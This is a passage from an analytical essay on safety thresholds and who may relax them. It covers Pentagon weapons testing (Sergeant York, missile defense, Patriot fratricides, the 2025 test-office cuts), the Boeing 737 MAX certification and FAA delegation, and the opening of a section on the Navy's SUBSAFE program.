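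The Army was under pressure to buy before test results improved. The helicopter threat was growing, though the country was at peace. The contract also offered later batches at fixed prices, so waiting could mean paying more.

Writers disagree about which weapon led Congress to act. POGO and Warren's letter name the Sergeant York and the M16 rifle, which had jammed in combat in Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* names the Bradley, an armored troop carrier. Congress was probably responding to several failures. The Bradley's clearest effect came in 1986, when Congress also made the office responsible for tests with live ammunition.

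The Pentagon left the director's job vacant until 1985. The first director, John Krings, arrived in time for a new round of Sergeant York tests, in which Army crews defended ground forces against helicopters and jets in mock battles. Krings reported that the gun did not protect the troops adequately and was too often out of action, although it improved in some respects on the gun it would replace. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York in August 1985, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion on it. He said its marginal improvements were not worth the cost of finishing the program.

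The reformers wanted this outcome, but it was an easy case for a threshold. Cancelling the gun saved about $3 billion, so cost and evidence both favored cancellation. The new office would have faced a harder test if acting on its findings had required the Army to spend more money.

### Ground-based Midcourse Defense

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is supposed to destroy long-range missiles in space. Satellites and radars detect a launch, computers predict the warhead's path, and a crew authorizes interceptors to launch from silos in Alaska or California. Each interceptor releases a *kill vehicle*, which has to use its own sensors to distinguish the warhead from debris and decoys, then steer into the warhead. No one can take over in those last minutes, so confidence in the system depends heavily on testing the automation.

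In December 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to field a first version of its missile defense system by 2004. Crews lowered the first interceptor into its silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. By then the program had attempted eight intercepts and hit the target in five. None of those tests had used the deployed interceptors' booster rocket, and beacons on the targets had helped the system track them. In April 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the system's effectiveness would be largely unproven when it went on alert. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch.

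The testing law did not prevent this deployment. In January 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had freed missile defense from the usual acquisition rules. The program could then field interceptors in small batches without a formal decision on full-rate production, the step that requires operational testing to be complete. In effect, the Pentagon overrode the testing threshold by treating the system as outside it. The law now names elements of the missile defense system, but it still requires operational testing only before production goes beyond the initial low rate.

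The test record since then is mixed. The deployed type of interceptor first hit a target in September 2006. Three consecutive intercept tests failed between 2010 and 2013, and the system was not tested against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile until 2017, when it hit the target. Through December 2023, it had hit its target in 12 of 20 attempts, including 7 of the 12 made after the first interceptor was installed.

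Defenders of the system reply that commanders would fire several interceptors at each warhead. If each one has a 60% chance of hitting and they fail independently, the chance that at least one of four hits is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974, or about 97%.

The weak assumption, as with twin-engine airliners, is that failures are independent. Engineers traced the December 2010 failure to vibration that disturbed the kill vehicle's guidance unit. Every kill vehicle of that model had the same unit, so four interceptors could all miss because of a shared fault. Crews also knew the test dates and the targets' general behavior in advance, so 60% may be too high for a real attack.

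The best argument for deploying the system in 2004 is that the United States had no other defense against a long-range missile from North Korea, and a poor defense might be better than none. With no existing defense to compare it to, an equivalent level of safety would have been the wrong test. But the argument assumes that leaders know how poor the defense is. A president who overrates it may take greater risks in a crisis, and without realistic tests he has little evidence to correct his mistake.

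The rush to field interceptors in 2004 came mainly from fear of North Korea and a deadline set by the president. There is little sign that the government was trying to save money, and early fielding was eventually expensive. The program began installing a newer kill vehicle before it had hit a target in a test, and GAO later found that the cost of demonstrating that vehicle had risen from $236 million to more than $1 billion. Cost did later become a reason to continue, because the Pentagon had already installed interceptors that it would have to repair or write off.

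### Patriot in 2003

The Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing both crew members of a British Tornado on March 23 and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2. Between those incidents, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy one and attacked it, but nobody was killed.

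The Patriot missile system has an automatic mode, in which it identifies targets and fires unless a person stops it, and another mode in which it recommends targets and leaves the firing to the crew. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode the default. The stated reason was speed, since a crew has very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Patriot had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

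The system misclassified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents the system was not in automatic mode and a person approved the shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the Army Research Laboratory, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a semi-automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

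Some of these faults were already known. Hawley wrote that operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying tracks and that the Army had not resolved the problem. A 2005 review of the system's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic equipment for telling friend from foe had performed very poorly and that training exercises had shown this repeatedly. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also judged the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software unsuited to the mission.

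The board's figures help explain why an automatic mode that suited one threat was dangerous in this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, it would make about four such mistakes during the war, nearly half the number of missiles it engaged. A test against missiles alone would not reveal this danger, which depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying.

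Wartime urgency explains part of the failure. The battery that shot down the Tornado was operating without its full communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not check the track with anyone who had a wider view. The crew also believed that it was about to be hit. But urgency does not explain the identification fault or the rote training, which the Army had had years of peace to correct. Cost may have played a part, since better equipment and more demanding training are expensive, but neither Hawley nor the board describes officials weighing a particular saving against the risk. The Patriot case therefore looks more like drift than a clear example of cost overriding safety.

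The Navy instead trained crews using Aegis, a similar system on its ships, to rely on their own judgment. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people, although Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. Putting a person in charge therefore does not remove the need for operational testing, which is meant to show how people and machines perform together under stress.

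### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, ended its contractor support within a week, and estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year.

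That is about four-fifths of the office's cost, which CBS News gives as roughly $377 million. It is also about 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion the department later proposed to spend in 2027. The Sergeant York alone had cost as much as six years of the saving, before adjusting for inflation. Warren's letter, which Representative Donald Norcross also signed, complained that as of May 2026 the department had still not supplied any analysis to justify the reorganization.

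Published figures for the staff cut range from about half to three-quarters, mainly because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) relied on a defense official who counted both civilians and military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* uses figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and separates authorized civilian posts from filled ones.

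| Source | What it counts | Before | Ordered level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Breaking Defense | Civilian posts filled | 106 | 30 |
| CBS News | Civilian employees | 118 | 30 |
| Military Times | Civilians and military staff | 94 (82 and 12) | 46 |

Military Times arrives at 46 by counting the office's one senior executive separately, whereas the memo seems to include that person among the 30 civilians. The difference between 106 and 82 civilians is harder to explain, but the official may have left out people in the office who were on the armed services' payroll. GAO's count of authorized posts is the best measure of what the office lost, but none of these figures includes the contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The office had recovered slightly by January 2026, when it had 45 authorized civilian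 posts.

GAO published its review in June 2026. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, having previously ranged from 237 to 266. (POGO's figures of 251 and 152 cover only the programs marked for operational testing.) Programs left the list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. The staff shrank by a larger proportion than the list, so the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from about two before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026.

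The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. Electronic warfare was one area where they lacked expertise. They also lost access to a contractor's database of test results for about two months. They said that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

GAO reported a risk but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. Its evidence comes partly from interviews with people whose office had just lost most of its posts. Still, the lack of known failures is weak reassurance, because a smaller office will find fewer of them. The programs the office dropped from operational testing include the Army's new XM7 rifle, which has a computerized sight. According to POGO, the office had said in its latest annual report that the rifle had a low chance of completing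 a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

### Fast-track programs

Many new weapons now go through the *middle tier of acquisition*, a pathway that skips some of the usual steps so the services can prototype and field equipment quickly. The test office has no explicit duty to oversee these programs. Congress gave it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch more of them, but by February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110, according to a Military Times report on GAO's findings.

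Staff told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live-fire testing, though GAO did not show that any service had done so. Avoiding tests this way would be a lawful version of what happened with missile defense in 2002. The service would not have to ask for a waiver or defend a bad result, because the testing requirement might never apply to the pathway it chose. Full oversight of all 110 fast-track programs might be wasteful, since some are small or experimental. But the services that want the weapons also choose the pathway, and GAO suggested that Congress consider writing these programs into the office's mandate.

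Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system that the Pentagon priced at $175 billion, may have been one cause of the cuts. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites several unnamed sources who said senior officials were frustrated when the office added the system to its oversight list. Hegseth's memo doesn't mention Golden Dome, and no public document confirms the sources' account. If the account is accurate, the $300 million saving was only part of the motive, and the office lost staff partly because it carried out its oversight duties.

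### Does testing delay weapons?

The main argument for the cuts is speed. Each service already has its own test organization, and the Pentagon said the change would remove duplication and return the office to overseeing tests. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who valued the office's work, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was also "burdensome" and that reducing its scope might make sense. In November 2025 Hegseth made the argument more broadly, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

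This makes some sense. Soldiers have to fight with the old weapon while they wait for a better one, so if the new weapon works, an extra year of testing can lead to more deaths. A threshold that ignores the danger of waiting can do harm, as a pledge to keep spotters in the freight yard might if the spotters were the people getting hurt. In wartime it can be reasonable to field a system with known faults if the crews know about them.

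However, the argument for cutting the test office depends on testing being a major cause of delay, and the available evidence suggests that it usually isn't. In 2011 the office helped review 67 delayed programs. Most had performed badly in tests, while problems conducting the tests had delayed only a small minority. The office had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reached a similar one, finding few significant disputes between the office and the programs it oversaw, and limited increases in cost and schedule.

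If a radar fails its operational test and needs a year of repairs, the fault causes the delay, but program managers might blame the test because the schedule slips just after it. Without the test, troops would have received the radar a year earlier with the fault still in it. Testing late does make repairs slower and more expensive. Earlier testing would address that problem, but it needs more of the testers' time, which the cuts reduced. According to Warren's letter, GAO found in December 2025 that Pentagon policies largely failed to reflect the practice of involving testers early.

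### What the law protects

The law still forbids full-rate production of a major weapon before operational testing is complete. Hegseth's memo did not change that, but it left the testing office to do the same statutory work with far fewer people. If the reviewers cannot keep up, either programs will wait or reviews will become less thorough. Less thorough reviews seem more likely because the department's stated priority is speed, and they would leave no waiver or missed deadline as evidence.

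Congress had tried to prevent these cuts. An older version of the office's statute, *10 USC 139*, said that the director "shall have sufficient professional staff." But it gave no number, so the secretary could cut three-quarters of the civilian posts and maintain that the rest were sufficient. After the cuts, Congress amended the U.S. Code to require the secretary to request a sufficient budget for the office each year. "Sufficient" is still undefined, as "confident" is when a company promises to wait until it is confident. A minimum number of reviewers for each program on the list would be easier to check, though a later Congress could repeal it and the department could still shorten the list.

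Publicity was another safeguard. A bad report does not bind the secretary, but it can embarrass the department and give Congress a reason to withhold money. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to open the collection, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI tools to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That is plausible, since details that are harmless separately can be revealing when combined. But the reports were already unclassified, and POGO has put copies online. The removal will do more to hide future findings from the public than old ones from a foreign government. Congress can still get the reports, but members who want to challenge a weapon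 will have less help from outside experts and the press.

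## Deciding who rules that the threshold is met: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Pentagon's test office can report that a weapon isn't ready but can't stop the order, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep a new airliner out of service. No new airliner design may carry passengers in the United States until the FAA issues a *type certificate* confirming that the design meets the safety rules. In practice, the manufacturer's own employees make most of the safety findings behind that certificate on the FAA's behalf, an arrangement called *delegation*. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented case of how delegation can fail.

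The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. It reads as if it was written to assign blame, but the internal emails and test results it quotes are hard to dispute.

### The race with Airbus

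In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing at first planned to respond with a new aircraft. In January 2011 the head of its airliner division, James Albaugh, told employees he doubted the company would put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, told Boeing it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, with commitments for 496 aircraft.

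One industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop, compared with $3 billion to put new engines on the existing 737. Keeping the 737 also meant Boeing could apply for an amended type certificate, which requires the manufacturer to show that the changed parts, and the areas those changes affect, meet current rules. Much of the rest can stay as the FAA approved it years before.

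None of this overrode a safety threshold, and a company may reasonably prefer to update an aircraft with a long record. But the choice shaped later safety decisions, because the MAX had to be similar enough to the previous 737 that airlines could move pilots to it with little retraining.

### A million dollars per aircraft

The FAA ranks the training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can consist of reading printed material, up to Level E. Boeing wanted Level B, which meant lessons on a computer and no time in a simulator. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the House committee that this was a "design objective."

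In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, agreeing to reduce the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017 Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a ruling against Boeing would have cost it at least $200 million, or $391 million if Southwest used every option. Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, which makes the penalty about 7 or 8 percent of the profit per aircraft. The program could have survived that, and Boeing probably worried more about its other customers, because a MAX that needed simulator time would have appealed less to airlines that already flew 737s.

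The contract was legal, but it gave Boeing a financial stake in a decision that belonged to the FAA. In 2013 managers turned down an engineer's request for a synthetic airspeed indicator, which would have given pilots a computed check on the speed sensors. They cited its cost and the risk that it would lead to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing publicly declared the threshold met, announcing that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course, while the FAA was still questioning this. The FAA did not rule until August 2016, when it provisionally approved Level B training, with lessons it expected to take about two hours. In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 replied "Boeing will not allow that to happen" when colleagues raised the possibility of a simulator requirement.

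### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher on the wing. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract this.

A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle grew too large while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots and used only one of the two sensors, so one faulty sensor could make the software push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. If the pilots corrected the movement,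 MCAS could repeat it a few seconds later.

The first version of MCAS was much weaker. Boeing designed it for sharp maneuvers at high speed, and it activated only when g-forces were also high. It could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 Teal and the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speed. The redesign raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, about four times as much, and removed the g-force condition at low speed.

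Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that Boeing had just made the system more powerful. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. Boeing also didn't redo its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. In effect, it declared that the stronger version met the threshold based on a safety analysis of the weaker one. Teal later said he approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

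### How MCAS escaped closer review

Aviation regulators apply different thresholds to different parts of an aircraft. The manufacturer first rates how serious each possible failure would be, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Rating of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

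According to Indonesia's accident investigators, Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major," which did not require the detailed failure analysis that more serious ratings do. A "catastrophic" rating would have required the failure to be 10,000 times rarer. It would also have ruled out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, because FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

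A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, logs about a million hours annually. At the highest rate allowed for a failure classed as "major", MCAS could wrongly push the nose down about ten times a year in that fleet. This is acceptable only if the pilots recover every time. Pilots were therefore the backup for MCAS, yet Boeing had removed MCAS from their manual.

Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly, and federal guidance allowed four seconds. But in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic." The finding appeared in at least six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA, and Boeing replied that it had not been required to share those documents. The slow response cast doubt on the assumption behind the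 rating, though one response does not show how most pilots would perform. Boeing could have tested more pilots at little cost.

Boeing's description of MCAS also mattered. In June 2013 employees worried that presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact," so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. Boeing told the committee in 2020 that the employees had agreed to keep the name MCAS, but the committee answered that they had agreed to do so only internally. Boeing had told the FAA that MCAS existed, mentioning it briefly in a 2012 list of changes. But under both the rating and the description, MCAS fell outside the stricter review.

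The MAX program also obtained an ordinary waiver. Current rules on cockpit warnings would have required a system that helps pilots decide which alert to deal with first. Boeing requested the waiver on the grounds that compliance was impractical. An internal presentation from 2012 included a suggestion to ask finance staff "how to structure our cost story." The FAA granted the waiver, as the rules allowed, and in this case it at least knew which requirement it was waiving.

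### The crashes

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain's maintenance report did not mention that they had cut the power. The next morning, the same aircraft took off as flight 610 with a new crew. MCAS activated more than 20 times as the crew tried to counter it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

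In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, which amounted to a temporary waiver. The FAA and Boeing had sent pilots instructions after the first crash, so they were again relying on pilots as the backup.

On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew followed the instructions and cut power to the stabilizer, but could not move it by hand at that speed and apparently turned the power back on. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

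MCAS was not the only cause. Indonesian investigators also criticized Lion Air's maintenance and the crew's coordination, and US and French investigators said Ethiopia's final report should have examined the pilots' performance more closely. But Boeing sold the MAX to airlines around the world, so a safe design had to tolerate a badly repaired sensor and a startled crew.

By January 2020 Boeing estimated that the crashes had cost it nearly $19 billion, almost 50 times the largest penalty in the Southwest contract calculated above. Unlike the freight yard firm, which gained by breaking its pledge, Boeing did not come out ahead. Nothing in the House committee's findings suggests that its managers weighed the penalty against a crash they expected. They seem to have protected the training target while believing that the aircraft was safe. A larger fine would have done little to change that belief,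 but an independent engineer with access to the ten-second result might have changed it.

### Whose employees made the findings

The FAA has delegated work to outside engineers for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, many of them employees of manufacturers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which it had fully implemented by 2009. Under ODA, the FAA authorized the company, which chose and managed its own representatives.

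Boeing had about 1,500 of these *authorized representatives*. They could inspect parts, run tests and find that a system complied with the rules, while the FAA kept the power to issue the type certificate. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them, and their questions usually went through Boeing managers before reaching FAA engineers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure." The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, or about one engineer for every 60 representatives.

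The FAA intended to delegate routine matters and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87 percent. A review panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found that the delegated work included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had at first kept.

The House committee documented four matters that representatives knew about and did not report to the FAA:

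- the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim
- the test pilot's ten-second response, which at least four representatives knew about
- one representative's concern in 2016 about repeated activation
- a broken alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed

The alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and a representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

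The committee acknowledges that some of this silence broke no rule. Some representatives had also asked the right questions, including one who asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But colleagues at Boeing dismissed or explained away such concerns, and the FAA never heard about them. This is the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. FAA test pilots knew about the MCAS redesign because they had taken part in the tests, but they did not tell the FAA offices responsible for pilot training and for overseeing Boeing. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, in 2022.

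### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

Moving decisions back to the FAA would not necessarily have made them stricter. If one of the MAX's engines burst, fragments could cut the cable that controls the rudder. The danger was well known. In 1989 fragments from a DC-10's engine cut its hydraulic lines, and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 1997 the FAA warned Boeing that any new engines on the 737 would reopen the question of how well the controls were protected.

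In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design, but at least six specialists refused to agree. An expert panel concluded in January 2017 that the managers' method fell below the minimum level of safety, and the board that had convened the panel supported its conclusion. The FAA certified the MAX anyway, against the advice of at least 18 of its own officials, 13 of them technical experts. The managers had effectively lowered the threshold by accepting weaker proof that the design met the unchanged regulation.

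The second case concerns the 787, whose wings contain a lot of carbon fiber and conduct electricity poorly. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a lightning strike and help keep the fuel from igniting. It then decided to leave out the foil and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019, but Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. That June, an FAA employee wrote that delivery schedules should not influence safety decisions.

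Boeing waited for approval before delivering any of these aircraft, but it had already built the wings, which made a refusal far more expensive, much as the houses did in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. One FAA official told the House committee that he thought Boeing was gaming the system.

Managers have the right to overrule specialists and sometimes should, since specialists can be too cautious about their own subject. The more serious criticism in the rudder case is that management never gave its experts a substantive answer. If managers had to publish their reasons for overruling a safety finding, outsiders could judge whether those reasons concerned safety or the delivery schedule.

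### The replies and the case for delegation

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules. An FAA draft review from February 2019, between the two crashes, found no violations, although it noted some assumptions about how pilots would react. In May 2019, Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, accepted that Boeing and the FAA should have treated MCAS as safety-critical. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported that the experts it interviewed did not think applying for a new type certificate would have produced a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect," because a new certificate would have required more modern safety features. The international panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed aircraft, but that the process did not adequately examine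 how the changes worked together.

Even if the MAX complied with the rules, I think Boeing in substance overrode a safety threshold with MCAS. The rules exist so that one broken part cannot bring down an airliner, and MCAS passed only because Boeing had rated the failure as less serious than its own test pilot had found it. A threshold gives little protection if the applicant can choose how strict a threshold to meet and doesn't have to disclose evidence against that choice.

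There is still a strong case for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone at the FAA could, and other countries' regulators delegate too. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The FAA would need a far larger staff to do that work itself, and it would probably have to hire many of those people from the manufacturers.

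Defenders also point out that US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights from 2010 to 2018. That record is extraordinary, but it is weaker evidence for delegation than it seems. It mostly reflects mature aircraft, some of which the FAA certified under the older system. It also excludes both MAX crashes because it counts only US airlines, even though Boeing's representatives and the FAA had approved those aircraft too.

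### What Congress changed

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared readings from both sensors and no longer activated repeatedly. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots, which Boeing had designed the program to avoid.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses several of these failures. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose any failure they have concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic, so Boeing could no longer say it had no duty to share a result like the test pilot's. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It must approve each representative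 the company selects and provide advisers for them, and supervisors who interfere with the representatives' work face penalties. The law also set a deadline for modern crew-alerting systems, but Congress later relaxed that deadline.

The law leaves delegation in place, and the representatives still work for the manufacturer. It does little about FAA managers who overrule their own staff. The duty to disclose may be its most useful change, because a regulator with two dozen engineers can't find out everything that 1,500 people know.

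### Giving back the power to certify aircraft

The FAA also took away Boeing's power to issue *airworthiness certificates*. A type certificate approves a design, while an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Inspectors issue it at the end of production, after checking that the aircraft matches the approved design. MCAS was a failure of design approval, since even an aircraft built exactly to the design would have had it. The broken sensor alert was a failure to match the approved design, which included a working alert.

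The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, when it found problems with production quality. FAA inspectors issued them instead. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. Investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that should have held the plug in place, even though the FAA was issuing the certificates at the time. An independent inspector at the end of the line can't easily see that bolts are missing behind a wall panel.

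In a trial that began on September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft on alternating weeks, which the FAA (2025) said would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. In February 2026, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that Boeing still had work to do before it could regain full authority (Lee, 2026). On July 17, the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could resume issuing all the certificates from July 20. It said that findings on production quality over eight months had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. As Airways points out, the decision does not mean that Boeing now certifies its own designs.

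The trial had a sensible design. Boeing's inspectors and the FAA's checked aircraft from the same factories in alternating weeks, so a large difference in their findings would probably have come from the inspectors rather than the aircraft. The FAA had a current baseline, could stop the trial at any time, and did not return full authority to Boeing halfway through. It also moved its own inspectors to earlier stages of production, where they are more likely to notice missing bolts.

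But the trial is weaker evidence about rare defects. At 38 MAXs a month, Boeing would build about 300 in eight months, roughly 150 of them in Boeing's weeks. Even if Boeing's inspectors missed no serious defect in those 150, the rule of three would give 95 percent confidence only that they miss such a defect in fewer than 2 percent of aircraft. The 787s would add to the total, but Boeing certified only some of the aircraft, so the real figure could be higher or lower. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, and they may have been more careful than they will be in five years. The pressure on them may grow, too. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the progress behind the decision as crucial to Boeing's plans to raise production and deliveries.

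The alternating weeks are a good model for returning a routine inspection task, where two teams can check similar items and compare results. They don't show whether Boeing's representatives would now challenge a rating like the one Boeing gave MCAS. To test that, the FAA could have its own engineers rate a random sample of possible failures without seeing Boeing's ratings, then publish how often Boeing's were more lenient.

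Neither FAA announcement defined "comparable" or specified what result would have meant the trial had failed. The agency promised continued inspections and audits but did not say what findings would lead it to take the power away again.

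## Giving safety engineers a veto: the US Navy's submarine program and NASA

The Boeing representatives who judged the safety of the MAX were paid by Boeing, which wanted the plane approved. In SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, engineers who are not responsible for cost or schedule can stop a submarine from going to sea. NASA tried to build something similar after the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003. Both organizations had to decide who may relax a safety requirement, as must any firm that makes a threshold commitment, although neither was deciding whether to automate a task.

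### The loss of the *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern US coast, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. The Navy's best reconstruction appears in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to a House committee by the officer who then had authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water shorted the electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. Ice then blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks, so the submarine could not rise.

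The Navy had some warning about the joints. *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, a new technique at the time, on the condition that the checks did not delay the ship. They found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints would have been substandard across the ship, but *Thresher* sailed with over 2,800 not tested with ultrasound.

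The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and it created SUBSAFE that June.

### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE covers only the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that bring the submarine back to the surface after flooding. The Navy lists these parts for each submarine in "boundary books." Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE does not address whether the submarine can complete its mission.

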